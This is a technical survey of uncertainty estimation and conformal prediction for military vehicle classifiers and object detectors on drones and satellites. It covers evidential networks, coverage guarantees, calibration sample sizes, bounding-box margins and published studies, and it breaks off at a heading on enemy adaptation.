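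Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, compared the uncertainty reported by evidential networks with a direct measurement. They drew 100 training sets from the same artificial two-class source, trained an ordinary network on each, and recorded how far the 100 predictions differed. That spread shows how much the prediction depends on which examples were in the training set. The evidential networks' ranges clearly differed from this spread, especially for inputs outside the training range, and trying other values of λ did not make them match.

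Jürgens and colleagues describe the regulariser as setting an uncertainty budget for the training data as a whole. Training can divide this budget among the images but cannot determine how large it should be. In their tests of one common type of loss without a regulariser, the Dirichlet parameters were still growing after 15,000 rounds, so the reported uncertainty depended on when training stopped.

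### Ranking inputs with one forward pass

Much of the defence still holds despite these objections, because an alarm only requires unfamiliar inputs to get higher uncertainty than familiar ones. If familiar vehicles get an uncertainty of about 0.03 and unlisted ones about 0.04, a threshold of 0.035 separates them, even though neither number measures missing knowledge. Jürgens and colleagues suggest that this is why evidential networks do well in tests with unfamiliar inputs. Shen and colleagues also accept the method as an efficient detector of such inputs.

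In the paper's tests on CIFAR-10, smaller values of λ always improved detection. The smallest was 0.0001, which by the paper's formula gives an uncertainty of about 0.001 for familiar images. The best setting for an alarm can therefore make the reported uncertainty implausibly low. The alarm threshold also has to be set again whenever the supplier changes λ or retrains the network.

A very small λ also creates a hardware problem. If evidence for familiar images reaches 10,000 and the compiler stores it in INT8, the stored values are about 79 apart. Evidence of 9 then rounds to zero, and the uncertainty in the three-class example rises from 0.25 to 1. The last layer should stay in floating point, as the final outputs of Park and colleagues' detector did. The evidential step itself requires a few extra additions and divisions.

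Recent work mostly treats the method as a practical shortcut. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), a study of clicks on search results, acknowledges that its training does not in theory produce the right spread, and uses a regulariser and early stopping to get a useful approximation. *ELLIPSE*, the robot navigation study that chose an evidential network for its speed, found that the network was well calibrated on training data but overconfident on test data from stairs. The study had to add artificial viewpoints to the training set and recalibrate the outputs on held-out data. Its network predicts positions instead of classes, but a vehicle classifier that moves to a new theatre faces a similar change in its input data.

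Gillis and Trappenberg also say that the scale of the evidence is hard to calibrate, and they describe two remedies for overconfidence on inputs far from the training data. Prior networks learn to output low evidence from examples of unfamiliar inputs. For a military classifier, these examples could be civilian vehicles and decoys, and the benefit depends on how closely they resemble what the enemy deploys. Posterior networks estimate how common an image's features were in training and reduce the evidence when those features were rare. In Shen and colleagues' tests on photographs, neither remedy had a clear advantage. Prior networks were sensitive to network design, and posterior networks had trouble with even a moderate number of features.

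An ordinary classifier can provide a baseline for an evidential network without being retrained. Shen and colleagues note that total evidence works much like the energy score, which is based on the sum of the exponentials of the class scores. For the earlier scores of 4, 2 and 1, the sum is 64.7. Subtracting 8 from each score cuts the sum to 0.02 but leaves the softmax confidence unchanged. Ordinary training does not control this sum directly, so it may be poor at detecting unfamiliar inputs. Before paying for special training, a buyer should see evidence that an evidential network detects vehicles outside the class list better than this baseline does.

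If the device has time for only one pass and the supplier can train several networks, distillation is a stronger option. The supplier first trains an ensemble, then trains a single evidential network to output a Dirichlet distribution that matches the spread of the ensemble's predictions. In tests by Shen and colleagues, distilled networks detected unfamiliar images and wrong labels better than the other evidential methods, especially on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. When the ensemble's networks were trained on different subsets of the data, the distilled network's reported epistemic uncertainty also fell as the training set grew. However, the distilled network inherits any error that all the ensemble's networks share, and there is no disagreement between them to reveal it.

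## Turning scores into prediction sets with a coverage guarantee

An evidential network's evidence and an ensemble's disagreement can both rank images by uncertainty, but neither has a fixed relation to the error rate. Split conformal prediction establishes one by setting a threshold on held-out labelled images. The simplest version requires the device to store only that threshold and make one comparison per label, which even a microcontroller can do.

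### A worked example with 99 calibration images

The engineer starts with a compiled classifier, a calibration set of n labelled images and a target error rate α. The procedure has three steps:

1. For each calibration image, calculate the nonconformity score of the true label. The simplest score is 1 minus the label's softmax probability, so it is close to 0 when the network is confident and right.
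2. Sort the n scores from smallest to largest. The threshold is the score of rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
3. For each new image, score every label on the list and keep those at or below the threshold.

Suppose a classifier has five classes: tank, carrier, truck, rocket launcher and fuel tanker. With n = 99 and α = 0.1, the rank is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.82, the device keeps every label with a probability of at least 0.18. A sharp image with a probability of 0.91 for tank gives the set "tank". A blurred image with probabilities of 0.48, 0.39, 0.06, 0.05 and 0.02 gives "tank or carrier". An image with nearly equal probabilities of 0.24, 0.21, 0.20, 0.19 and 0.16 gives a set of four labels.

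The proof of coverage treats the new image as the hundredth member of the group. Assume that no two of the 100 true-label scores are equal. Under exchangeability, the new image's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. If its rank is 90 or lower, at most 89 calibration scores lie below it, so it does not exceed the 90th calibration score and the set contains the true label. If its rank is 91 or higher, at least 90 calibration scores lie below it and the set misses the true label. Therefore

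P(the set contains the true label) = 90/100 = 0.90

For other values of n and α, the probability is k/(n + 1), where k is the rank from step 2. Because k is rounded up, this probability is at least 1 − α and exceeds it by less than 1/(n + 1). Angelopoulos and colleagues show that tied scores can raise coverage but never bring it below the target. INT8 rounding makes ties more common, so a coarsely quantised output can lead to larger sets than necessary, but the guarantee still holds.

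The coverage guarantee holds regardless of the classifier's quality, but the scoring rule has to be fixed before calibration. Calibrating on training images would make the threshold too low, because a network usually fits them better than new ones. Choosing the network that does best on the calibration set also breaks the strict guarantee, so that choice needs a separate set of images.

### What the average leaves out

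The 90% coverage guarantee is an average, so all the misses can fall in one group. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) gives the extreme case of sets that are always right for 90% of a population and always wrong for the other 10%. If a drone takes 10% of its images in fog, or at long range, its prediction sets could miss the true label in all of those images and still meet the target.

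The average can also hide errors in the sets an operator is most likely to act on. Suppose 500 of 1,000 images get all five labels and the rest get one each. The five-label sets cannot miss a listed vehicle, so all 100 misses the guarantee allows can fall among the single-label sets. Those sets, such as one containing only "tank", would then be right about 80% of the time. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend measuring coverage separately for sets of different sizes, which would reveal the problem.

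No useful method can guarantee 90% coverage for every individual image. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that, when inputs vary continuously, a method that guarantees coverage of 1 − α for each input under every possible data distribution must include each label, however implausible, with probability at least 1 − α. For 90% coverage with five labels, the sets would contain at least 4.5 labels on average.

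The engineer can guarantee coverage for each group of images, such as day and night, by defining the groups in advance and calculating a separate threshold from each group's calibration images. The device then has to determine which group a new image belongs to, which is easy for day and night but harder for fog.

A stricter overall target avoids that difficulty. If at least 10% of the images are foggy and the engineer sets α = 0.01, the prediction sets will miss the true class for at most 10% of the foggy images, even if every miss occurs in fog. The device doesn't need to recognise fog, but the sets become larger in clear weather too.

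### Calibrating each class separately

A buyer may want the guarantee to hold for tanks alone as well as on average across all vehicles. The engineer can group the calibration images by true class and find a threshold for each class. The device does not know the true class of a new image, so it compares each label's score with that label's threshold.

Suppose the classifier often confuses carriers with other vehicles, and the thresholds are 0.70 for tank and 0.95 for carrier. An image with probabilities of 0.62 for tank and 0.08 for carrier has scores of 0.38 and 0.92, so the device keeps both labels. The single threshold of 0.82 would have dropped "carrier". Separate thresholds raise coverage for carriers by adding the label to more sets, including many for images of other vehicles.

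For α = 0.01, the method needs at least 99 calibration images of each class, because (99 + 1) × 0.99 = 99 and the threshold is the largest of the 99 scores. With 98 images, the threshold would have to be the 99th smallest of 98 scores, which does not exist. It is then set to infinity, and that class's label appears in every prediction set. Five classes need at least 495 images, and the 40 vehicle types in ATRNet-STAR would need 3,960.

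Public military data barely reach this minimum. The MSTAR test set that Ye and colleagues used averages about 240 images per vehicle type. Splitting it evenly between calibration and testing would leave about 120 images per type for each.

A newly fielded enemy vehicle may have only 20 usable images. The smallest error rate that gives a finite threshold is then 1/21, or 4.8%. The engineer can accept that rate for the new vehicle or pool its images with those of similar types, such as all tracked armoured vehicles, for calibration. Pooling guarantees coverage only on average over the group, so the new vehicle could still have much lower coverage than the others.

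### The coverage of one calibrated device

The guarantee also averages over all the calibration sets that an engineer might have collected. A buyer gets one device with one threshold, and its long-run coverage may be above or below 90%. If the images are independent and no scores are equal, this coverage follows a Beta distribution:

coverage ~ Beta(k, n + 1 − k)

This distribution arises because the share of future scores below each calibration score behaves like a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the k-th smallest of n such numbers follows this distribution. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) derives the same distribution and notes that coverage varies more when the calibration set is smaller.

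| Calibration images | Rank of the threshold for α = 0.1 | Actual coverage of about 95% of devices | Rank needed for 95% assurance of at least 90% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 91st | 0.84–0.95 | 96th |
| 1,000 | 901st | 0.88–0.92 | 916th |

Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000 calibration images for most purposes. *Conformal inference for cell type annotation with graph-structured constraints* (2024), a biological study, uses the same rule of thumb and reports that coverage would fall between 88% and 92% in about 96% of calibrations. Nearly half of all devices calibrated this way would still have coverage slightly below 90%.

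If a contract requires the delivered device to reach at least 90% coverage, the engineer has to use a higher threshold. The last column gives the rank that leaves at most a 5% chance of falling short. Using that rank raises the average coverage to 95% with 100 calibration images and to 91.5% with 1,000, so the larger calibration set allows smaller prediction sets for the same assurance.

Small samples are a particular problem for class-by-class calibration with strict targets. At α = 0.01, each class requires a minimum of 99 calibration images, which guarantees at least 99% coverage only on average. With 99 images, the actual coverage for the class on any one device has a 37% chance of being below 99% and a 5% chance of being below 97%. With five separately calibrated classes, the chance that at least one is below 97% rises to about 22%.

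A calibration set of video frames can contain less independent data than its size suggests. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that the Beta law requires independent data, while the average guarantee needs only exchangeability. A thousand frames from ten flights cover only ten sets of weather, terrain and vehicles, so coverage on the next flight can vary far more than the table indicates. Frames from those flights may also not be exchangeable with frames from a new one, in which case the average guarantee fails too. The engineer should collect calibration images from as many separate flights as possible and take only a few from each.

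### How the score affects the size of the sets

Any scoring rule fixed in advance gives the same guarantee, so the engineer can choose the one that produces the most useful sets. Angelopoulos and Bates report that the plain softmax score gives the smallest sets on average but tends to cover difficult groups too rarely and easy groups too often. It can also produce an empty set when no label has a high enough probability.

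Adaptive prediction sets (APS) try to spread the coverage more evenly. The APS score of a label is the sum of all probabilities from the largest down to that label. For the blurred image above, the scores are:

| Label | Softmax probability | Plain score | APS score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Carrier | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.87 |
| Truck | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Rocket launcher | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
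| Fuel tanker | 0.02 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

APS has its own threshold, computed from the same calibration images. If that threshold is 0.95, the basic rule keeps "tank", "carrier" and "truck". To avoid empty sets, many implementations also keep the label that takes the sum past the threshold, which adds "rocket launcher" here. This extra label can push coverage well above the target.

Regularised adaptive prediction sets (RAPS) add a penalty to the scores of labels far down the ranking. With a penalty of 0.1 for each place after the second, the score for truck rises from 0.93 to 1.03 and the score for rocket launcher from 0.98 to 1.18. The penalty makes long sets less likely, which matters more with hundreds of classes than with five.

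*Softmax Is Not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh et al., 2026) compared these scores on civilian photographs. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 labels, APS and RAPS sets both averaged about 3.1 to 3.2 labels at α = 0.1. At α = 0.01, APS sets averaged 25.8 labels and RAPS sets 30.9. The target error rate therefore affected set size much more than the choice between the two scores did. A buyer who asks for 99% coverage should first find out how large the sets would be.

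A weak classifier keeps its coverage by returning larger sets. If the five-class network gave random probabilities, its true-label scores and the threshold would both be high. The device would then keep about 4.5 of the five labels on average, and these sets would contain the true label 90% of the time without helping to identify it. Akhavan Attar and colleagues saw a milder case when they trained the CIFAR-100 network with fewer images of some classes than of others. Coverage with APS stayed at 90%, but the average set grew from 3.2 to 8.4 labels. A coverage figure therefore means little without the average set size and the share of single-label sets.

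With an ensemble, a dropout network or a last-layer Laplace approximation, the engineer calculates any of these scores from the averaged or corrected probabilities. Angelopoulos and Bates explain that using a Bayesian model's predicted probabilities as the score gives the smallest sets on average if the model's assumptions are correct. If the assumptions are wrong, the sets still have the promised coverage but may be larger than necessary.

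In the earlier Laplace example, the correction for an unusual image changes the tank, carrier and truck probabilities from 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04 to 0.53, 0.27 and 0.19. If calibration set the minimum probability for including a label at 0.18 in both cases, the prediction set would grow from one label to three. A test on the mission's own images is needed to measure how much an ensemble or Laplace shortens the average set. An ensemble that raises accuracy by only one or two percentage points may not shorten the sets enough to justify its extra forward passes.

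### A test with few drone images

The closest published test to a small drone classifier uses civilian footage. Pourkamali-Anaraki (2025), in *Aerial Image Classification in Scarce and Unconstrained Environments via Conformal Prediction*, took single frames from drone videos on YouTube and sorted them into seven classes, including fire, flood and traffic collision. He had 386 images for training, 261 for calibration and 112 for testing. He took networks already trained on large photograph collections, retrained only the last layer and repeated the experiment with 50 random splits of the data. The results without temperature scaling were:

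| Network and score | Coverage, α = 0.2 | Labels per set | Coverage, α = 0.1 | Labels per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2, plain softmax | 81% | 1.14 | 91% | 1.75 |
| MobileNetV2, APS | 92% | 1.86 | 95% | 2.48 |
| MobileNetV2, RAPS | 92% | 1.91 | 95% | 2.59 |
| ResNet-152, plain softmax | 80% | 1.06 | 89% | 1.62 |
| ResNet-152, APS | 89% | 1.70 | 93% | 2.29 |
| ResNet-152, RAPS | 89% | 1.69 | 93% | 2.45 |

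Randomly chosen sets would have to contain 6.3 of the seven labels on average to reach 90% coverage, so sets of fewer than two labels are informative. Pourkamali-Anaraki recommends APS and RAPS for high-stakes uses because their coverage almost always exceeded the target. With plain softmax scores, coverage fell to 83% in one trial with a 90% target (α = 0.1).

The figures support APS less than this suggests. With 261 calibration images and no tied scores, the basic rule gives average coverage of at most 90.4%, so the 95% probably comes from including the extra label that takes the sum past the threshold. An engineer can get the same coverage from plain softmax by lowering α. With MobileNetV2, plain softmax at α = 0.1 and APS at α = 0.2 had almost the same coverage, 91% and 92%, and similar set sizes, 1.75 and 1.86 labels. The study did not compare coverage across classes or conditions, where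 APS is supposed to help most.

The low result of 83% is also less concerning than it looks, because chance alone can explain the variation between trials. Coverage with plain softmax had a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points across trials. Chance would produce about 3.4 points, which combines 1.8 points from the Beta law for 261 calibration images with 2.8 points from counting successes on only 112 test images.

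Temperature scaling changed coverage by about one percentage point or less in most cases, but its effect on set size depended on the network. For APS at α = 0.1, it reduced the average set from 2.48 to 2.30 labels with MobileNetV2 and raised it from 2.29 to 2.50 with ResNet-152. The fitted temperature was below 1 for MobileNetV2, which sharpened the probabilities, and above 1 for ResNet-152, which flattened them. Pourkamali-Anaraki fitted the temperature on the same images that set the conformal threshold, so the coverage guarantee no longer strictly holds, although fitting one number to 261 images probably makes little difference. With enough data, it is better to use separate images for the two steps.

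The study's experiments compared small and large networks without quantising or pruning any of them, although it presents the results as promising for compressed models. With plain softmax at α = 0.1, MobileNetV2 (about 3.5 million weights) needed only 0.13 more labels per set than ResNet-152 (about 60 million). This is useful evidence for choosing a small network, but the study did not test how INT8 affects set size, so the engineer should compare the sets from the compiled INT8 network with those from the original.

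### Vehicles missing from the label list

Even a set that contains all five labels omits the correct label for an unlisted vehicle such as the self-propelled gun. The guarantee does not apply to an image of the gun because it is not exchangeable with the calibration images, which all showed listed vehicles.

Unlisted vehicles therefore reduce overall coverage. If 10% of the vehicles in an area are unlisted and the sets cover 90% of the rest, overall coverage is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. Lowering α can raise this figure towards 90% but never above it. An enemy can reduce it further by fielding new types, which is one of several ways to break the guarantee by changing the inputs.

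An operator may not be able to tell from the size of a prediction set that an object is outside the network's label list. Akhavan Attar and colleagues tested a CIFAR-100 network on photographs of places, which are not among its labels. At α = 0.1, the average RAPS set grew only from 3.1 labels for familiar images to 3.7 for the places, and the average APS set grew from 3.2 to 6.2. The scores depend on softmax, so a confident wrong answer produces a small set. For example, if the network labels a gun "tank" with a probability of 0.95, the set contains only "tank".

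Including the energy score described earlier can make the sets grow more for unfamiliar images. Akhavan Attar and colleagues multiplied each nonconformity score by a factor that is large for familiar images and small for unfamiliar ones. APS sets for the photographs of places then grew to an average of 86.8 of 100 labels, while sets for familiar images stayed at 3.2. With RAPS, the same change raised the average for unfamiliar images to only 5.5. Photographs of places also differ from the training images far more than a self-propelled gun differs from a tank, so the sets could grow much less for a new military vehicle.

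Chakravarthy, Ashby and Zelnio (2024), in *Calibrated confidences and prediction sets for open set SAR ATR*, studied unknown classes in automatic target recognition with radar images. They adapted networks using only a small amount of measured data for training and calibration. They then calibrated the confidences on problems with and without unknown classes and used them to form prediction sets at an error rate chosen by the user. Better confidences can express more doubt about an unknown vehicle, but the set still cannot include its class. The shortage of measured data also makes the actual coverage less certain, as the Beta law shows. Simulated radar images would enlarge the calibration set, but the guarantee would then depend on whether they are exchangeable with real ones.

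A supplier can add an "other" class and train it on civilian vehicles, decoys and less common military types. The guarantee then covers "other" vehicles like those in the calibration set, but not a new type that looks more like a tank than like any of those examples.

The engineer can also use the ranking argument behind the coverage proof to limit false alarms from a separate warning signal, such as a distance score. If the engineer calculates the distance score for 99 images of listed vehicles and sets the alarm to go off above the 95th smallest, at most 5% of new images of listed vehicles will trigger it on average. With 90% coverage, at least 85% of these new images will then trigger no alarm and get a set that contains the true label, again on average. The engineer can estimate the detection rate for unlisted vehicles only by testing the alarm on types kept out of both training and calibration.

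## Guarantees for object detectors and their bounding boxes

The label sets in the previous section apply to images of a single vehicle. A detector first has to find the vehicles in a whole scene, so it can make four kinds of error. Each kind of error depends on a setting that an engineer can calibrate after training.

| Error | Setting | Quantity to limit |
|---|---|---|
| Missed vehicle | Confidence cut-off | Average share of vehicles missed per image |
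| Box where there is no vehicle | The same cut-off, moved the other way | Average number of false boxes per image |
| Misplaced box | Margin added to each side of the box | Share of vehicles not fully inside their boxes |
| Wrong label | Threshold for including a label | Share of vehicles whose label set omits the true class |

### Conformal risk control

Split conformal prediction limits yes-or-no errors, such as a set that omits the true label. A detector's misses are a matter of degree, since finding nine of ten tanks in an image is better than finding two. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to such graded errors. The engineer defines a loss for each image, such as the share of its vehicles that the detector misses, and a setting λ that can be raised to reduce the loss. For example, if the detector keeps every box with a confidence of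 at least 1 − λ, it keeps more boxes and misses fewer vehicles as λ rises.

The engineer measures the average loss R(λ) on n calibration images and raises λ until, for the first time,

n/(n + 1) × R(λ) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α

where B is the largest possible loss for one image. The expected loss on a new image is then at most α.

With 200 images, B = 1 and α = 0.1, the condition becomes (200 × R + 1)/201 ≤ 0.1, so the measured miss rate R must be at most 0.0955. With 50 images the limit is 0.082, and with 1,000 it is 0.0991. With fewer than nine images, even a measured miss rate of zero fails the condition.

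We can see why the rule works by supposing that the engineer also knew the new image's loss at every λ. The engineer could then choose the lowest λ at which the average loss over all 201 images is at most α. This choice does not depend on the order of the images. Under exchangeability, the new image is equally likely to be any of the 201, so its expected loss at that λ is also at most α. In practice the engineer does not know the new image's loss, so the rule assumes the worst value, B, and therefore chooses the same λ or a higher one. A higher λ never increases the loss, so the expected loss is still at most α.

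The rule is not much stricter than necessary. For independent images without tied scores, Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the expected loss is at least α − 2B/(n + 1), which is 0.09 in the 200-image case. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) describes how to use the unused part of the error budget. With 200 images, the engineer can recover at most about one percentage point, but with 30 images the unused part can be as large as 6.5 points.

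The guarantee again holds on average over possible calibration sets. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested this on medical images, using 1,000 calibration images and α = 0.1 to limit the average share of a gut polyp's pixels that a network missed to 10%. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the miss rate averaged 9.9% with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points, so many splits exceeded 10%. Keeping the miss rate within the limit on each delivered device again requires a stricter α.

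### Choosing the confidence cut-off

The figures below are for a hypothetical vehicle detector, measured on 200 calibration images.

| Confidence cut-off | Average share of vehicles missed | False boxes per image |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.210 | 0.2 |
| 0.25 | 0.130 | 0.9 |
| 0.12 | 0.097 | 2.8 |
| 0.10 | 0.094 | 3.5 |
| 0.05 | 0.060 | 11.0 |

For α = 0.1, the rule selects a cut-off of 0.10. At a cut-off of 0.12, the detector also misses fewer than 10% of the vehicles in these images, but its miss rate is above the limit of 0.0955.

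The engineer can limit false boxes in the same way by raising the cut-off instead of lowering it. The loss must have a maximum, so the engineer might cap the count at 20 false boxes per image (B = 20). A limit of two false boxes per image then requires a measured average of at most 1.91. In the table, only cut-offs of 0.25 and above meet that limit, but the miss limit requires 0.10 or below, so the buyer has to relax one limit or find a better detector.

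Images without vehicles can make the miss rate look better than it is, because each one has a loss of zero. If half of the 200 calibration images are empty, the detector can miss 19% of the vehicles in the other half and still meet the limit of 0.0955. A drone camera records mostly empty ground, so the engineer should calibrate the miss rate only on images that contain vehicles. The guarantee then applies to new images that contain vehicles.

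Averaging by image also gives a lone vehicle as much weight as a convoy. Suppose 90 images show one vehicle each and ten show a convoy of 20. A detector that finds every lone vehicle but misses every convoy has an average loss of 10%, although it misses 200 of the 290 vehicles. Counting each vehicle as a separate case corrects the weighting, but vehicles in the same image share light and background, so they provide less independent evidence. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) offers another remedy, limiting the average loss over a chosen percentage of cases with the highest losses. For the worst 10% of images in this example, that average would be 100%.

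No cut-off can recover a vehicle if the detector outputs no box for it. This can happen when two tanks stand close together and the software deletes one box as a duplicate. The proof by Angelopoulos and colleagues requires the loss on every image to be at most α at the most cautious setting, and this requirement fails if some vehicles never get a box. An engineer can meet it by making the most cautious setting "send the whole image to an analyst" and counting no misses for an image sent this way. If the calibration then selects this setting, the detector is not good enough to meet the target α.

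### The UK defence study

The most direct military evidence comes from *The Uncertain Object* (Copley, Finlay and Hiett, 2024), a paper from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl). The work was motivated by Tyche, a 150 kg surveillance satellite that UK Space Command launched in August 2024. Tyche processes images in orbit and has limited bandwidth for sending them down, so a detector could help decide what to transmit. The test images came from another satellite, Vision-1, at a resolution of 3.5 metres, and from a public set of drone images of floating objects.

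Copley and colleagues trained a separate YOLOv5 nano detector, a small network suited to light satellites, on each dataset. They used conformal risk control to choose the score cut-off and compared two scores, objectness alone and the usual confidence score. They set target error rates of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 for the satellite images and 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 for the drone images, and applied them to both the share of objects missed and a stricter yes-or-no error. They also counted the detections each setting produced.

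In both sets, some real objects had scores close to zero. Finding them would require a cut-off close to zero, which would let through many of YOLO's raw boxes. Copley and colleagues regard misses as generally the most serious error in intelligence work, but warn that too many false detections frustrate analysts. The scores were distributed very differently in the two sets, so a cut-off calibrated for one camera and detector should not be reused for another.

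Copley and colleagues set a target error rate of 0.2 for box position on the satellite images. Many boxes hardly changed in size, but a poor detector could need much larger ones, and lower target error rates generally made the boxes larger. They conclude that conformal methods expose a detector's uncertainty simply and effectively. The study supports that conclusion for choosing settings, but its detection targets for the satellite images allow the detector to miss 30% to 50% of objects. At 3.5 metres per pixel, a seven-metre tank is only about two pixels long, and calibration cannot add the missing detail.

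### Adding a margin to the box

A box that cuts off part of a vehicle can mislead a classifier or an analyst working only from the crop. To calibrate a margin, the engineer pairs each detected vehicle in the calibration set with its predicted box and measures how far the true edge lies outside the predicted edge on each side. Each side's margin is a conformal threshold set at an error rate of α/4. Since the four error rates add up to α, all four true edges lie inside the enlarged box with a probability of at least 1 − α.

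With 199 detected vehicles and α = 0.1, the margin for each side is the 195th smallest error, because 200 × 0.975 = 195. Suppose the margins are 4 pixels on the left, 5 on the right and 3 each at the top and bottom. A box of 40 × 20 pixels becomes 49 × 26, a 59% increase in area. A distant vehicle's box of 10 × 5 pixels becomes 19 × 11, about four times the area. A multiplicative margin avoids this by dividing each error by the width or height of the predicted box before setting the threshold, so small boxes get small margins.

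In *Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Detection of Railway Signals*, Andéol, Fel and colleagues (2023) tested both types on images from videos of 25 French railway lines. They used 700 images for calibration and 395 for testing, with a target coverage of 90%.

| Boxes | Detected signals fully inside their boxes |
|---|---|
| Original | 10.6% |
| With additive margin | 92.1% |
| With multiplicative margin | 89.4% |

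The original figure is low partly because a box that cuts off a single pixel of the object counts as a failure. The multiplicative margin added 21% to 22% of the box width on each side, 37% of its height at the top and 21% at the bottom. On average, the boxes grew to 2.26 times their original area. Boxes of that size may be acceptable to an analyst, but they do not help a drone that aims at the centre of the box, and they would overlap in a dense column.

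Requiring the box to contain the whole object is often stricter than the task needs. *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control* (2023) explains how risk control can replace that requirement with a looser loss. For example, the engineer could limit the average share of a vehicle's area outside its box, which usually allows smaller margins.

Most box guarantees apply only to objects the detector finds. If a detector finds 80% of the vehicles and its boxes fully enclose 90% of those, only 72% of all vehicles are fully enclosed. Mukama (2024), in *(Smaller) bounding box prediction regions*, states the same limitation for a method that reduces the margins by modelling how errors on the box's sides vary together.

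The choice of detector therefore matters more than the margin. The railway study used DiffusionDet because, with a loose requirement for box position, it scored 0.839 for average precision, a standard measure of detection quality from 0 to 1. YOLOv5s, a much smaller detector, scored 0.239. Neither had been retrained on railway signals, so the gap might narrow with training. But a buyer who chooses the smaller detector to stay within the power budget cannot assume that conformal calibration will make up for the signals the detector misses.

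### Combining the class, the box and the cut-off

Margins that depend on the vehicle's class can be too small when the label is wrong. If carriers need a margin of 4 pixels and rocket launchers need 12, a launcher mislabelled as a carrier gets only 4. *Adaptive Bounding Box Uncertainties via Two-Step Conformal Prediction* (Timans, Straehle and colleagues, 2024) first forms a label set with 99% coverage for each class and then uses it to choose the margin. If the set is "carrier or launcher", a margin of 12 pixels is enough for either. With 90% box coverage in the second step, the combined guarantee is 0.99 × 0.90, or 89.1%.

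The two-step method can also adapt the margin to each object. One version runs several detectors and widens the margin where their boxes disagree, but the Swedish drone described earlier cannot run several detectors on each frame in time. Another version uses extra outputs to predict a lower and upper limit for each edge. It needs only one pass, but the supplier has to train those outputs. Timans and colleagues state that both versions still cover only detected objects.

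Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, calibrate the cut-off, the margin and the label sets together. This is difficult with one calibration set because the cut-off determines which boxes are available for setting the margin. The method therefore calculates two cut-offs. The device uses a cautious one, which assumes the largest possible loss on the new image. The engineer sets the margin and the label threshold using an optimistic one, which assumes no loss and so keeps fewer boxes. The ideal cut-off, which depends on the new image's unknown loss, lies between the two. Calibrating with fewer boxes makes the margins slightly larger than necessary, which preserves the guarantee.

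The method pairs every real object with the nearest predicted box, even if the detector missed the object. A missed object counts as a failure unless that box, once enlarged, happens to contain it. The guarantee therefore covers all objects, unlike those of the earlier methods, but it does not ensure a separate box for each one. In the basic version, one large box around a truck can also count as containing the tank beside it.

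Risk control relies on the loss never rising as the setting becomes more cautious, and pairing can break this assumption. Lowering the cut-off is more cautious because it adds boxes, but a real object may then be paired with a new box that is nearer and has the wrong label, which raises the loss. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the expected loss can then come close to B, whatever the target. Replacing the loss at each setting with the highest loss at that setting or any more cautious one restores the guarantee, but can enlarge the boxes and label sets. To limit this growth, Andéol and colleagues discard all boxes with a confidence below 0.001 before calibration.

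The tests used MS-COCO, a benchmark of everyday photographs, with 2,500 images for calibration and 2,500 for testing. The target error rates were 5% for box position and 5% for labels, so 10% for both together. With the detector DETR, the measured combined error was between 8.3% and 10.0%. Label sets contained only 1.04 to 1.07 classes on average. On a scale where 1 means no change in box size, the result was 1.58 when whole objects had to be inside the box and 1.06 when the method instead limited the share of their area outside it.

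These results are for the best combinations of loss, pairing rule and margin type. Many others produced far larger boxes or label sets. As with the choice of network, a buyer has to choose the combination using separate images. The detector also kept an average of 19 or 26 boxes per image, depending on the loss used for the cut-off, which could be more crops than a drone has time to check. The calibrated settings take almost no time to apply. *Sequential Conformal Risk Control for Safe Railway Signaling Detection* (Andéol and Masséna, 2025) has since applied the approach to railway signals.

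### Conformal boxes on satellite hardware

*TriCCOT* (Dorise, Bellizzi and colleagues, 2026), from the French space agency CNES and the research institute IRT Saint Exupéry, adds a conformal step to a detector for satellites. A first network proposes boxes, the conformal step moves each edge by a calibrated amount, and a small second network classifies the crops. The target error rate for the boxes is 0.15, or 0.0375 per side. The detector ran on a Versal VCK190, an FPGA board, at 25 W, more than the 15 W maximum rating of the standard Orin Nano.

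| Step | Time per 640 × 640 image |
|---|---|
| Proposing boxes (INT8) | 29.1 ms |
| Conformal step (floating point) | 2.4 ms |
| Choosing the crop size | 0.1 ms |
| Classifying crops (INT8) | 3.9 ms |
| Total | 35.5 ms |

The conformal step takes 2.4 ms, about 7% of the total. It needs only four subtractions per box for at most 70 boxes, so most of that time is probably data handling, which an engineer might reduce. The total excludes 44.3 ms of image preprocessing on the board's general-purpose processor. If the two stages run one after the other, each image takes about 80 ms, and the rate would fall from the 28 images a second that Dorise and colleagues report to about 12 or 13.

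On DIOR, a civilian benchmark of overhead images with 20 classes, removing the conformal step lowered mean average precision from 76.5% to 69.1% and the share of objects found from 53.8% to 25.5%. The conformal step enlarges the crops, which probably helps because the classifier sees the whole object and some of its surroundings. However, the comparison used crops with no enlargement at all, and a fixed margin of, say, 20% might give much of the same benefit. The result is therefore stronger evidence for larger crops than for conformal calibration.

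Dorise and colleagues evaluated the box adjustment by detection accuracy and did not measure how often the adjusted boxes contained the whole object. They describe the guarantee as covering 85% of real objects, but it can apply only to objects for which the first network proposes a box. Mean average precision on real raw satellite images of vessels was 25.3%, the best result among the detectors that could run on the FPGA. That is still low enough that missed and misclassified vessels would concern a naval user more than the width of the margin.

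## How enemy adaptation breaks the coverage guarantee

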